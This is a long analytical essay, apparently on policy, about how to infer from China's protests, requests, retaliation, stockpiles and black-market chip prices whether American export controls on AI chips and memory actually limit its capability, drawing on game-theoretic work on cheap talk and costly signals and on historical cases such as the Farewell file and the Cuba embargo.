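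In his worked example, each issue has a 60% chance of being important to the speaker. Peace with both issues settled the speaker's way is worth 50 to him, and war is worth 20. Losing an unimportant issue lowers the value of peace by 5, and losing an important one lowers it by 35, so he would go to war over an important issue but accept losing unimportant ones. A speaker who cares only about the first issue gets 45 if he says so, because the listener concedes that issue and keeps the other. If he claims that both are important, there is a 64% chance that she gives him everything and a 36% chance that she gives him nothing and he goes to war, which is worth 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 20 = 39.2 on average. He does better by admitting that the second issue is unimportant to him, because bluffing would risk losing the first.

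The listener learns a lot when the speaker says that only the first issue is important. Her estimate of the chance that he would fight over it rises from 60% to 100%. If he says that both issues are important, her estimate of the chance that he would fight unless he got both rises only from 36% to 69%, because he also says this when neither issue is important to him. Trager proves that some lying of this kind occurs in every equilibrium.

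Trager argues that a demand also carries more information when it asks for the concession the listener is least likely to make, because the speaker has passed over an easier gain. In his example, the United States might have won concessions on Laos or a nuclear test ban by giving way on West Berlin, and Soviet leaders could see that it had not given way. At their 1961 meeting in Vienna, John F. Kennedy told Nikita Khrushchev, "We are not now talking about Laos."

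Such talk can fail for reasons unrelated to the issues. If each side believes that offering to compromise shows weakness, neither will offer, and neither will see evidence that the belief is wrong.

### The memory request of August 2025

Beijing's request for access to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the nearest thing to a comparative statement in the chip dispute. On 10 August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had told experts in Washington that Beijing wanted the HBM controls relaxed as part of trade talks ahead of a possible summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. According to a Reuters summary in TechCentral's *China pushes US to loosen AI chip curbs* (2025), the newspaper's explanation was that the controls hampered efforts by Huawei and other Chinese companies to develop their own AI chips.

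The evidence that Beijing made this request is better than the evidence that it ranked memory above everything else. The Reuters summary contains no comparison, but a short summary reposted by AI Gossip (2025) describes China as "much more worried" about HBM than about Nvidia's chips. The Congressional Research Service's account, in which Beijing pressed for memory instead of the H20, also suggests that memory mattered more. But Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025) noted that Nvidia had by then reportedly made its 15% deal with Washington, so Beijing may have asked for memory simply because it no longer needed to ask for the H20. Beijing's security complaint about the H20, which it could now get, is better evidence that it really ranked memory higher.

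The claim to test is that by mid-2025 the control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was limiting China's output of AI chips more than the other chip controls were. This claim is about the controls' effect on capability. General complaints about American controls would be consistent with any ranking of those effects. Asking for memory is more informative because Beijing could have had to give up the chance to ask for something else.

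Beijing's request for memory is weaker evidence that memory is the tightest bottleneck if Beijing had other reasons to ask for it. Beijing might prefer Huawei's chips to Nvidia's as a matter of industrial policy, and so ask for memory even if the shortage were fairly mild. An analyst who suspects such a preference should use a likelihood ratio nearer 1.4 than 3.

Experts who call HBM a chokepoint agree with what the Chinese officials' request implies. Their judgement is about engineering, so it adds to the evidence from the officials' statements, unless the experts based their view on those statements. Counting unused processors and memory at the factories would give much better evidence, because finished processors pile up if memory is the bottleneck, and memory piles up if processor production is.

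The sources were anonymous, and Reuters reported that the White House, the State Department and China's foreign ministry did not immediately respond to requests for comment. People who wanted to keep the HBM control had a reason to publicise that Beijing wanted it lifted. One insider told the Financial Times that relaxing the controls would be "a gift to Huawei and SMIC", China's leading contract chipmaker. Senators made the same argument from the embassy letters, and anyone making it benefits from describing Beijing's request as urgent.

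Suppose there is a 20% chance that the ranking came from somebody along this chain instead of from Beijing, and that it would then have come out the same way whatever the truth. The ratio of 3 falls to about 2.3 and the ratio of 1.4 to about 1.3. From a starting point of 50%, the analyst ends up somewhere between 57% and 70%. (These figures are illustrative too.)

Beijing may also have asked for what it thought it could get. In June 2025, Wang Yiwei, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, expected a different trade, in which China would speed up approvals of rare earth exports for civilian use and Washington would relax its controls on older chips (MNI, *China Advisors Hopeful Of US Trade Deal By Mid-August*). Wang was not speaking for the government, but his forecast suggests that the items under discussion changed with the state of the talks.

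HBM looked like a difficult request in August, given the warnings from American experts, and on Trager's reasoning that makes the request more informative. But Semafor reported that experts thought Trump might see the controls as a bargaining chip for a summit with Xi, and he was already letting Nvidia sell the H20. Chinese officials may have judged that HBM was winnable for the first time. An analyst would want to know which other requests they considered and dropped, but no public source lists them.

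### Who else is listening

The officials made their request to experts in Washington, but a ministry spokesperson answers reporters while all of China can listen. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows how a second audience changes what a speaker can credibly say. The speaker knows which of two facts is true, and he gains or loses when each audience believes the truth instead of the opposite. In private, an audience can believe him only if he gains from its believing the truth, whichever fact is true. In public, his gains and losses with the two audiences add up, and the total must be a gain whichever fact is true.

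The table shows their five cases with illustrative numbers. Each pair gives the speaker's gain from telling the truth, first if a control hurts and then if it doesn't.

| Case | Gain with audience A | Gain with audience B | Total in public | Who can believe him in private | Can they believe him in public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 | Both | Yes |
| One-sided discipline | 3, 3 | −1, −1 | 2, 2 | A only | Yes |
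| Mutual discipline | 3, −1 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | Neither | Yes |
| Subversion | 1, 1 | −3, 1 | −2, 2 | A only | No |
| No communication | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | −2, 2 | Neither | No |

Speaking to two audiences at once can make a company's claims more credible, an effect called mutual discipline. A chipmaker might want lenders to think it has plenty of memory and subsidy officials to think it has none. Neither group could trust what the chipmaker told them in private, but it can't tell both stories in public, so its public statement may be informative.

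A ministry that answers to a patriotic public at home is probably closer to the subversion case. It might admit a shortage in a closed meeting but not on camera, where the admission would look like weakness. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that if heads of state had to negotiate entirely in public, the result might be nothing but "vacuous posturing". So Chinese officials may have something more specific to say in private, even though the Commerce Ministry's published replies are empty.

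*The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) found that the White House responded differently to public and private Soviet statements when judging Moscow's resolve during the Berlin Crisis of 1958–63. Moscow was then trying to force the Western powers out of West Berlin. The study used more than 18,000 declassified documents: State Department cables recording what Soviet officials said in private, translated broadcasts and press releases recording what Moscow said in public, and White House papers recording how American leaders interpreted these statements.

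In a draft from April 2018, Katagiri and Min describe coding about 1,900 passages from the documents by hand for signs that the Soviet side would use force, then training a statistical model to code the rest. To measure actions, they went through 1,601 New York Times articles and found 91 hostile events. In 81 of these, soldiers stopped or detained Western military convoys and transports. Katagiri and Min tested whether the White House produced more papers expressing concern about Soviet resolve in weeks with more threats or more hostile events.

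Actions had the largest effect. In the draft's estimates for high-ranking Soviet officials, one additional hostile event raised the number of worried White House papers by 12% to 15% of its weekly average over the long run. One additional private threat raised it by 5% to 8%. Public threats had no effect distinguishable from zero. Public statements also varied more in how threatening they were, which fits the idea that they addressed several audiences at once.

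The study measures what American officials believed, and they could have been wrong. It also relies on timing, so if one event alarmed the White House and prompted Soviet diplomats to speak in the same week, the alarm would look like an effect of the diplomats' words. The study concerns willingness to fight, which a government usually wants its rival to notice, whereas the target of a trade restriction may want to hide the harm. It gives an analyst reason to look for private remarks, but not to believe them automatically.

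A crisis in October 1973 shows how hard it is to test these theories on single cases. During the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Moscow proposed that the two superpowers send troops together and hinted that it might otherwise send its own. Washington rejected both ideas and put its forces on alert. Trager thinks Soviet leaders backed down partly because they took the double refusal as a sign of resolve. Katagiri and Min argue that many of those leaders thought the alert was an attempt to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal, and that private messages settled the dispute.

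The memory request falls between private and public talk. Chinese officials were not speaking to a home audience, so they had one less reason to say things they didn't mean. But people who discuss trade negotiations with Washington experts can expect some of what they say to reach journalists, and may choose their words accordingly.

### A record of honesty

Speakers who will meet the same listener again have a further reason to be honest. In *The Might of the Pen*, Sartori (2002) models diplomacy as cheap talk between states that will have more disputes in future. A state caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate afterwards and is less likely to get its way in the near future, so it benefits from honesty even when a bluff might have worked. In *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005), Sartori argues that states sometimes give way on lesser issues for this reason, and in return get their way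 more often on the issues they care about most. One of her cases, which Trager recounts, is Lyndon Johnson's distinction in 1968 between American interests in Berlin and in Czechoslovakia. If Johnson had threatened to fight for Czechoslovakia without meaning it, Moscow would have had less reason to believe him about Berlin.

Most Chinese protests about chips cannot build or damage such a reputation. A statement that the ministry "strongly opposes" a policy contains no prediction that could prove false. The "necessary measures" it promised in October 2023 were so vague that it would be hard to tell whether it ever took them. A government that objects to nearly everything also gives up the advantage Sartori describes, because it never visibly lets a lesser issue go.

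The ministry's conditional threat of November 2026, over the rule on remote access, is easier to check. An analyst could write down the threat, its condition and the date, and look again in six months. If Beijing has acted, the next threat of this kind deserves a higher ratio than the illustrative 1.5 used earlier, and if it has done nothing, a lower one. The condition is loose, though, so Beijing could explain inaction by saying that talks are under way and that Washington has not yet insisted.

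## Which actions count as costly evidence

Retaliation is good evidence that a control hurts its target only if retaliating would be worthwhile for a target that the control hurts but not for one that it doesn't. Economists call an act that meets this condition a *costly signal*. If Beijing carries out its threat over the remote-access rule, commentators will probably infer from the expense of retaliating that the rule must be hurting China, but governments also pick expensive fights for reasons unrelated to the harm they have suffered.

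### The condition, with numbers

Suppose lifting a control is worth 10 to a target whose capabilities it hurts, but only 2 to a target that it barely affects and that would just like to avoid the paperwork. Retaliation costs either target 2, perhaps in lost exports, and has a 40% chance of getting the control lifted. (The payoffs and probabilities in this section's examples are illustrative.) The hurt target expects to gain 0.4 × 10 = 4, more than the cost, so it retaliates. The unhurt target expects to gain only 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so it doesn't. An analyst who sees retaliation can conclude that the control hurts the target's capabilities.

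Suppose retaliating also brings the target a side benefit of 1.5, whatever the imposer does. The target's own mining firms might get higher prices, or other countries might become more careful about offending it. The expected gain is now 5.5 for the hurt target and 2.3 for the unhurt one. Both gains exceed 2, so both targets retaliate and the analyst can't tell from the retaliation whether a target was hurt.

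Retaliation shows whether a target was hurt only if its cost lies between what an unhurt target and a hurt target would expect to gain from it. That range is 0.8 to 4 without the side benefit and 2.3 to 5.5 with it, so a bigger retaliation, costing 3, would be informative again. If retaliating cost 6, neither target would do it, and we couldn't tell them apart.

The analyst usually doesn't know the side benefit. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that it is large enough to make an unhurt target retaliate, the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3, and an estimate of 50% rises to 77%. At 70%, the ratio is 1.4 and her estimate rises only to 59%. Judging an act therefore depends mostly on finding out what else the target got from it.

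Research on war uses an equivalent condition. Slantchev (2004), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, quotes the political scientist James Fearon as saying that mobilising an army conveys information only if it carries "some cost or disincentive that affects low-resolve more than high-resolve states". In the example above, the cost is 2 for both targets, but it deters only the one with little to gain.

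### Four ways to pay

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can sink costs, such as by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Or they can tie their hands, such as by making a public threat that would lose them support at home if they backed down. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war. Fearon admitted that real leaders don't always fit the model, and that it was unclear why the logic that rules out bluffing fails in some cases.

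Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, identifies two more kinds of costly signal by considering when the speaker bears the cost and whether that cost depends on carrying out the threat. The examples in this table are hypothetical acts by a target of technology controls.

| Kind of cost | When the target pays | Does carrying out the threat change the bill? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
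| Sunk | At once | No | It scraps foreign chips already running in state data centres |
| Reducible | At once | Yes, it recovers some of the cost | It fills warehouses with foreign memory before threatening to stop buying any |
| Instalment | Later | No | It signs an irrevocable ten-year contract to support a domestic chipmaker |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it backs down | Its leader announces the date on which mineral exports will stop |

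Real acts usually both sink costs and tie the actor's hands. Slantchev points out that mobilising an army costs money and also improves the chance of winning, which makes fighting more attractive afterwards. Similarly, a government that sets up an office to license mineral exports spends money and makes its next embargo easier. A company can tie its hands by making statements to investors, since the law punishes false ones.

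Quek tested how people react to each kind of cost in experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened war over a piece of territory, and that its threat had cost it 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly". They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat. With sunk, instalment and tied-hands costs, only a high cost made the threat more credible than a costless one. With reducible costs, credibility rose from 0 to 2 and again from 2 to 10.

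Those results are about whether a threat looks genuine, while an analyst of export controls wants to know whether the control hurts, and the answers can differ. A target that has stockpiled foreign memory can more believably threaten to stop buying it, because it could live with the consequences for a while. The stockpile is weaker evidence about whether the target is short of memory today. The experiments also measured what onlookers believed, not whether they were right. In an earlier experiment by Quek, players with more at stake were more likely to sink costs, but their opponents gave way equally often with or without the signal.

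*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applies the four kinds of cost to artificial intelligence. Its examples of tying hands include public commitments to test AI models and votes in international bodies. Licensing requirements for algorithms and large investments in testing facilities are sunk costs. Tools that track the chips in a data centre impose instalment costs, and investment in interpretable models is a reducible cost. The paper's three case studies cover military AI, governments' promotion of "democratic AI" and companies' decisions about releasing language models.

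These examples are about signalling restraint or commitment, so they don't show whether a restriction has hurt anyone. The paper also defines a costly signal as one whose sender loses something "if they back down". That fits tied hands but not sunk costs, because the sender can't recover sunk costs either way. Its warning that not all signals are intentional is more useful here. A Chinese laboratory that buys smuggled chips isn't trying to send Washington a message, so the purchase is harder to dismiss as posturing.

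### What the common acts prove

The table lists six things that targets of technology controls do, with the strongest conclusion each one supports.

| Act | Good evidence that | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Offering a concession in exchange | The target values relief above what it offers | It may offer to lift a restriction that it created in order to trade it |
| Retaliation | The target expects the fight to pay | It may want leverage, whatever the control does |
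| Stockpiling | Buyers expect supply to get worse | The stock postpones the harm that it seems to prove |
| Subsidies for substitutes | The government wants its own industry | The programme may be older than the control |
| Black-market premium | Buyers want more than reaches them at the official price | The price doesn't show how much they go without |
| Covert procurement | Buyers will take legal risks to get the item | The item may be arriving in large numbers |

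In June 2025 China made a concession to get American controls removed. Cui Fan, a trade-law professor who advises China's Commerce Ministry, describes the deal in a post translated in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*. In late May Washington had told three makers of chip-design software to suspend services to Chinese customers, blocked three shipments of ethane and paused licences for sales to COMAC, China's state aircraft maker. At talks in London on 9 and 10 June, China agreed to approve qualified applications for export licences, and the United States agreed to remove a series of restrictions. Foreign media had reported that Washington took these measures because China was slow to resume exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets.

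China's apparent concession was to ease restrictions it had imposed only in April. Giving up something it had held before the dispute, such as a long-standing tariff, would have been stronger evidence of its needs. The deal also covered software, aircraft parts and ethane together, so the terms don't show which of the three Beijing most wanted back.

Subsidies, like protests, have a baseline problem. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that supports the American chip controls, argues in *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) that the controls didn't cause China's drive for self-sufficiency, because China's national chip fund dates from 2014, several years before the controls took shape. But if Beijing was already subsidising chips, the subsidies can't show that the controls hurt, either. A sudden increase aimed at one restricted product, such as high-bandwidth memory,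 would be better evidence.

Stockpiles need the same care, since buyers stockpile when they fear a control as well as when one is hurting them. FDD expects that Chinese firms would stockpile American parts if Washington *repealed* its controls. An analyst would have to know when the goods arrived to interpret a stockpile.

### What a black-market price shows

FDD makes a stronger claim about smuggling, arguing that a black market for chips "proves that export controls bite, not that they fail". It reasons that smuggled chips arrive in small, irregular batches, at large markups and without warranties, whereas training a big AI model takes a large, steady supply of identical hardware.

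Reported prices for servers built around Nvidia's B300, one of its most advanced chips, allow a test. American controls bar sales of the B300 to China. *倒卖B300*, an investigation by the business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), puts the factory price of a server in the United States at about $550,000 and gives quotes from Shenzhen for April to October 2026. Dealers' prices for the months before come from the Financial Times, as reported in TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026). The latest quotes come from Ferreira (2026), *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, and 方 (2026), *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*. The table converts yuan at about 6.7 to the dollar.

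| When | Quote for one B300 server in China | Multiple of $550,000 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 4 million yuan ($0.6 million) | 1.1 | TechNews |
| April 2026 | 5.5 to 7 million yuan ($0.8 to $1.0 million) | 1.5 to 1.9 | 财经杂志 |
| June 2026 | Over 8 million yuan ($1.2 million) | Over 2.2 | TechNews |
| September 2026 | Over 15 million yuan ($2.2 million) | Over 4.1 | 财经杂志 |
| 10 October 2026 | Over 17 million yuan ($2.5 million) | Over 4.6 | 财经杂志 |
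| Late November 2026 | Up to $3.4 million | Up to 6.2 | Ferreira |
| Early December 2026 | $3 million | 5.5 | 方 |

At the end of 2025 there was already a black market, but smuggled servers cost little more than the factory price, assuming that price was about the same then. The existence of smuggling therefore didn't prove that the control was even raising buyers' costs, and the control seemed to be leaking freely. A year later the markup was enormous. The B300 had been banned all along, so something other than the ban had changed. By June, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) had linked higher prices to tougher action against smugglers and a customs freeze. Servers with the A100, a five-year-old chip, had tripled in price to as much as $82,000.

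The size of the premium is better evidence than the existence of the market, but it measures how much buyers will pay for one more server, not how many servers have been lost. Suppose Chinese firms would buy 100 servers at the official price, and that their purchases fall by *e*% for each 1% rise in price. At five times the price they would buy 100 × 5^(−*e*) servers. That is 72 servers if *e* is 0.2, because they need them almost regardless of price, and 20 if *e* is 1. The same premium is therefore consistent with losing 28% of supply or 80%. Neither figure counts Huawei's chips, older Nvidia chips or computing power rented abroad. If enforcement were perfect, there would be no smuggled servers and so no premium to observe.

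The quotes are also a poor record of what people paid. One middleman whom 财经杂志 followed spent two months chasing B300s without closing a deal. On his third day in Shenzhen, he went to a hotel where a server owner was supposedly staying and found forty or fifty middlemen outside. Buyers who could wait paid less. A contract dated 8 September set a price of 10.3 million yuan for delivery in four to eight weeks, about a third below that month's spot quotes. Part of the discount reflected the risk that the seller would break the contract, because prices were rising so fast that he could pay a 30% penalty and still make more by reselling.

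A world chip shortage could raise Chinese prices even if the controls had no effect. Rents separate the two explanations better than sale prices do. According to 方, the rent for a B300 in China rose by nearly 10% between mid-November, when Washington announced the remote-access rule, and early December. In the United States it fell by about 7%, from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 in late November. A world shortage would have raised both. However, the gap overstates China's loss, because the same rule probably lowered the American rent. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers were offering thousands of B300s meant for data centres with Chinese customers, and that Asian data centres were trying to rent their spare capacity to Americans.

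Some of the scarcity comes from Beijing, which had not let its AI companies buy the advanced chips that Washington had approved, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). That leaves more buyers competing for smuggled chips.

FDD's point about small batches has weakened since 2025. A salesman told 财经杂志 that B300 servers arriving through what he called proper channels came in lots of at least 128, or 1,024 chips at eight to a server. An investor described a private data centre in Guizhou province with about 512 H200 machines, 128 H100s and 64 B300s, all rented to one large internet company and running at full load. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, traced restricted chips reaching China through university purchases and transshipment in Southeast Asia. It also examined the owners behind a chip importer it valued at $4.6 billion. Other sightings are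 much smaller. Liu reports in *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* that a security firm found 32 B300s, enough for four servers, on systems linked to the state-owned China Telecom.

By late 2026 the premium was strong evidence that the control was raising costs. Whether it was also limiting capability depends on how many chips arrived, and each chip that investigators find in China is evidence both that buyers needed chips and that they got them.

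### The rare-earth controls of October 2025

On 29 September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its controls to any company at least half-owned by firms on its Entity List or its list of military users. By Cui's count, about 1,100 organisations in mainland China were on the Entity List, and this "affiliates rule" spread the restrictions to many thousands. On 9 October China's Commerce Ministry issued seven notices. Several put more rare earths, battery materials and related equipment under export control. Another extended China's licensing rules to certain goods made in other countries if listed Chinese rare-earth materials made up 0.1% or more of their value, and copied the American 50% ownership test.

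After Xi and Trump met on 30 October, each side suspended its measures for a year. A year later each extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The American extension is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) and the Chinese one in AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

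The retaliation arguably showed that the affiliates rule did harm. It came ten days after the rule, copied its central test, and ended in a deal that suspended both. Cui calls it a reciprocal response to about 20 new American measures in less than a month. He also says the rule did damage within a day, when the Dutch government, under American pressure, froze the Chinese owner's control of the chipmaker Nexperia.

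But Beijing had been preparing for years. A senior American official told the Financial Times that China couldn't have designed such a complex system in two weeks, and Cui concedes that this is partly true. In 2019 the Communist Party called for Chinese laws that would apply abroad, and regulations in force since December 2024 gave the ministry the power it used in October. Beijing may still have been harmed, since a government can prepare a measure in advance and use it only after an injury. But the preparation made the October action easier to take, and so less informative.

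The London deal had also made retaliation look more likely to work, because Washington had until then insisted that its export controls were not negotiable. Suppose that in the earlier example the chance of success rises from 40% to 60% and the cost falls from 2 to 1. The unhurt target now expects to gain 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which is more than the cost of 1, so it retaliates as well, even without a side benefit. Beijing's success in June therefore made its retaliation in October weaker evidence of harm.

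Beijing also restricts exports in disputes that involve no new technology restriction. It restricted certain rare earths in April 2025, two days after Washington announced its "reciprocal" tariffs. In 2026 it put 40 Japanese organisations on its export control list after a quarrel over the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan, according to *From “Apprentice” to Practitioner* (2026), a commentary from RSIS in Singapore. An analyst therefore cannot infer from a Chinese export restriction alone that another country has restricted China's access to chips.

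RSIS notes that each use of these measures drives customers to look for other suppliers and makes China look unreliable. This damage is about the same whether or not the American rule hurts China. A government that cared little about the dispute would not accept the damage, but one that wanted leverage before a summit might.

The dates count against reading the retaliation as proof of lost capability. Ten days is too soon for most factories to run out of anything, so at best Beijing was reacting to harm it expected. The Chinese measures may have ended quickly because they worked, so their short life doesn't show that little was at stake. In Slantchev's model, the players who care most can mobilise so heavily that the opponent gives way without a fight, while those who care somewhat less end up fighting.

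An analyst might think Beijing was 80% likely to retaliate if the affiliates rule seriously threatened Chinese industry and 50% likely if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.6, so the retaliation raises her estimate that the threat was serious from 50% to 62%. The retaliation is much better evidence that Beijing had found a tool that worked on Washington.

### The Farewell lists

Slantchev describes the political scientist Robert Jervis's older distinction between signals and *indices*. An index is evidence that an actor either can't manipulate or would find too costly to manipulate. Records that a target writes for its own use are close to indices, if an outsider can get hold of them.

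The best-known example in technology controls is the file supplied by Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer whom French intelligence code-named Farewell. Vetrov worked in Directorate T, which collected Western science and technology. In 1981 and early 1982 he gave the French about 4,000 secret documents, including lists of the equipment and designs that Soviet industry wanted from the West and records of what the KGB had already obtained. François Mitterrand told Ronald Reagan about the source at a summit in Ottawa in July 1981.

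These lists were not meant for Washington, so their compilers had no reason to exaggerate or hide a shortage to mislead it. The lists also named specific items that Soviet industry lacked and thought worth an intelligence officer's time.

A planted file could have looked the same, so the French and Americans had to consider whether Moscow had planted this one. The best evidence against that was the damage the file did to Soviet intelligence. It exposed KGB officers and agents in many Western countries, and France expelled 47 Soviet officials in April 1983. A deception service might give up a few agents to make a false list believable, but it would hardly give up a large part of its own collection network.

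An item could appear on a genuine Soviet list because it was barred by CoCom, the committee through which the Western allies coordinated their bans on strategic exports. It could also appear because stealing it was cheaper than paying in dollars, or because a Soviet design bureau wanted to check its own work against an American model. Only the barred items are evidence about the controls, so an analyst would have to sort the list by whether a Soviet buyer could have ordered each item legally. A ministry that didn't pay for the theft would probably ask for more than it needed, and KGB officers had a motive to praise whatever they brought home.

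An unfilled request is evidence that a control, or a company's own security, was keeping something from Soviet industry, while a record of a successful theft shows that the barrier had failed, at least for that item.

Washington used the lists to sabotage Soviet purchases as well as to judge Soviet needs. Gus Weiss, a White House official who worked on the file, later wrote that he had proposed secretly altering the products the KGB was looking for and then supplying them, and that flawed chips and turbines reached Soviet users. After that, the performance of Soviet equipment built with stolen parts was not reliable evidence about the export controls, because the United States had tampered with the parts.

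## Why targets protest without harm and deny real harm

Unlike the Soviet officials who compiled the Farewell lists, a government that publicly denounces or dismisses a foreign restriction wants something from its listeners, and may want it whether or not the restriction hurts.

The table sets out the main motives. Here a measure "bites" if it limits the target's capability.

| | The target complains | The target shrugs |
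|---|---|---|
| The measure bites | It wants relief and thinks that asking may bring it | It wants to make the control look futile, deter a tighter one, calm investors or hide its workarounds |
| The measure doesn't bite | It wants a bargaining chip, someone to blame, sympathy abroad, a legal record or allies among the imposer's exporters | It has nothing to gain from a quarrel, or is saving its objections for another one |

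An analyst can see which column the target is in, but she needs to know the row.

China's reaction over ZTE in 2018 belongs in the top left. ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, had illegally sold equipment containing American chips to Iran and then broken its settlement with the US government, so the US cut off its supply of American chips. *China’s New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that ZTE's production and sales stopped, that it was close to bankruptcy within months, and that Xi Jinping personally asked Donald Trump to intervene, which Trump did. ZTE's trouble was clear even without Xi's request, but most cases are less clear.

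### Complaining without harm

It is hard for a target to use a harmless measure as a bargaining chip. If the target convinces the imposer that the measure hurts, the imposer will demand large concessions for lifting it, even though the target doesn't need it lifted. The complaint helps the target only if it can trade the grievance itself, for instance by dropping a lawsuit in return for something it wants. The target's demands are therefore useful evidence. A target that accepts compensation elsewhere may have manufactured its grievance, although it may also have decided that the imposer would never change the measure.

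A legal complaint needn't reflect much harm either. China challenged the October 2022 chip controls at the World Trade Organization, where a government that proves a breach of the rules doesn't also have to prove that it lost trade.

A target can also complain to recruit exporters in the country imposing the restrictions. The embassy letters of 2021 had that purpose. The same motive probably explains why China's Commerce Ministry described American chip companies' losses as heavy in October 2023 but gave no figure for China's own, since Nvidia, unlike Huawei, could lobby in Washington.

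Critics think Cuba complains about the US embargo to shift blame and win sympathy. The United States has restricted trade with Cuba since the early 1960s, and Cuba's government publishes a yearly estimate of the damage before the UN General Assembly votes on a resolution against the embargo. Its 2025 report estimated the loss at about $7.6 billion for the year to February 2025, 49% more than the year before, and about $170 billion since the embargo began. The report also gave a total of about $2.1 trillion, calculated as if the dollar had kept its value in gold, up from about $1.5 trillion a year earlier. Nearly all of that increase came from the price of gold.

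Cuba's tally of embargo losses counts exports it might have sold to Americans and the extra cost of buying from distant suppliers. These losses are real, but their size depends on how much Cuba would have produced and sold without the embargo, and its government chooses that assumption. The US International Trade Commission concluded in 2001 that the sanctions had historically had a minimal overall effect on Cuba's economy, largely because Soviet aid had made up for them. That finding came from an agency of the country that imposed the sanctions, and Washington has tightened them since.

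Some critics think the Cuban government is better off with the embargo. Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, argued in 2010 that the Castros didn't want it to end because they would lose their excuse for Cuba's failures. People who share this view often point to February 1996. Bill Clinton was resisting a bill to tighten the embargo when Cuban fighter jets shot down two small planes flown by an exile group, and he signed the bill the next month. Cuban officials answer that Washington could test the theory by lifting the embargo.

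Barack Obama ran part of that test when he and Raúl Castro agreed in December 2014 to restore diplomatic relations. Castro kept asking for the embargo to end, which a leader who needed it as an excuse would have had reason to avoid. But only Congress could lift it, and Congress didn't, so Castro could ask with little risk that it would end. Cuba's government may well want the embargo gone and still use it as an excuse. It would publish its yearly tally for either reason, so publication is weak evidence of how much damage the embargo does.

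### Denying real harm

A target that plays down a painful control often wants the government that imposed it to think it is futile. Whether this helps the target depends on that government's policy. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* (July 2025) contrasts two American approaches. The Biden administration had tried to freeze the level of chip that China could buy. The Trump administration was moving towards a "sliding scale", which would let Nvidia sell better chips as Washington judged that Huawei's had improved. Rhodium pointed out that this gave Beijing a further reason to promote its own chips, since their progress would force Washington to relax its controls.

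Under a freeze, the same boast could lead to tighter controls. According to Brookings, the models that DeepSeek released in January 2025 were almost as good as the leading American models and were optimised for the H20 chip, which the US government still allowed. The government responded by restricting the H20 that April.

Exaggeration is easier when outsiders can't check the facts. Rhodium reported that US government sources put Huawei's 2025 production capacity at 200,000 Ascend chips, while other estimates, which included chips Huawei had obtained through front companies, reached 700,000 or more. A claim anywhere in that range would have been hard to disprove.

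A target's show of confidence may also deter further controls, since officials are less likely to tighten a policy they expect to fail. This may have been one purpose of the prediction by China's Foreign Ministry in October 2022 that the chip controls would "isolate and backfire" on the United States.

A chipmaker's managers have a reason to sound calm even during a real shortage, because lenders and engineers may leave if they think the company will fail, making failure more likely. A laboratory that relies on smuggled or rented chips has a reason to say nothing, because explaining how it copes would help American officials stop it. Sanctioned governments have hidden damage before, often for several of these reasons at once.

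### A control that the target finds useful

A target may also protest against a control that it would rather keep. A rival's ban on chip exports gives the target's chipmakers customers at home, and the rival takes the blame for the higher prices. If the target's government banned the same chips itself, its own technology companies would blame the government.

*Chip export controls absent from China-US summit*, a May 2026 note from the consultancy Trivium China, suggests that Chinese officials will tolerate the American controls as long as Washington doesn't dramatically escalate, because the controls force Chinese companies to work with Chinese chips while domestic chipmakers catch up.

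Such a government still has reasons to protest. It protests against nearly everything, so silence would stand out, and visible anger may reassure the country imposing the control that it is working. A general protest would therefore be unsurprising, unlike a costly attempt to get the control lifted.

### Working back from the audience

The table matches each aim with the people the speaker needs to reach and the kind of statement that would reach them.

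| Aim | Audience | Statement to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Gain a bargaining chip | The imposer's negotiators | A named measure and a price, shortly before talks |
| Shift blame | People at home | Claims that foreigners caused a shortage or failure |
| Win sympathy | Other governments | Appeals to international law, and large totals |
| Build a legal record | Judges and trade panels | Dates, treaty articles and named goods |
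| Recruit exporters | The imposer's companies | Estimates of those companies' lost sales |
| Make the control look futile | The imposer's politicians | Claims that a domestic product matches the foreign one |
| Deter a tighter control | The imposer's officials | Predictions that it will backfire, perhaps with a threat |
| Calm investors | Shareholders and lenders | Months of stock in hand, unchanged delivery dates |
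| Hide workarounds | Customs and enforcement officers | Ignorance, or assurances that everyone obeys the law |
| Keep a useful control | The imposer and the public at home | General protests, but no serious request to lift it |

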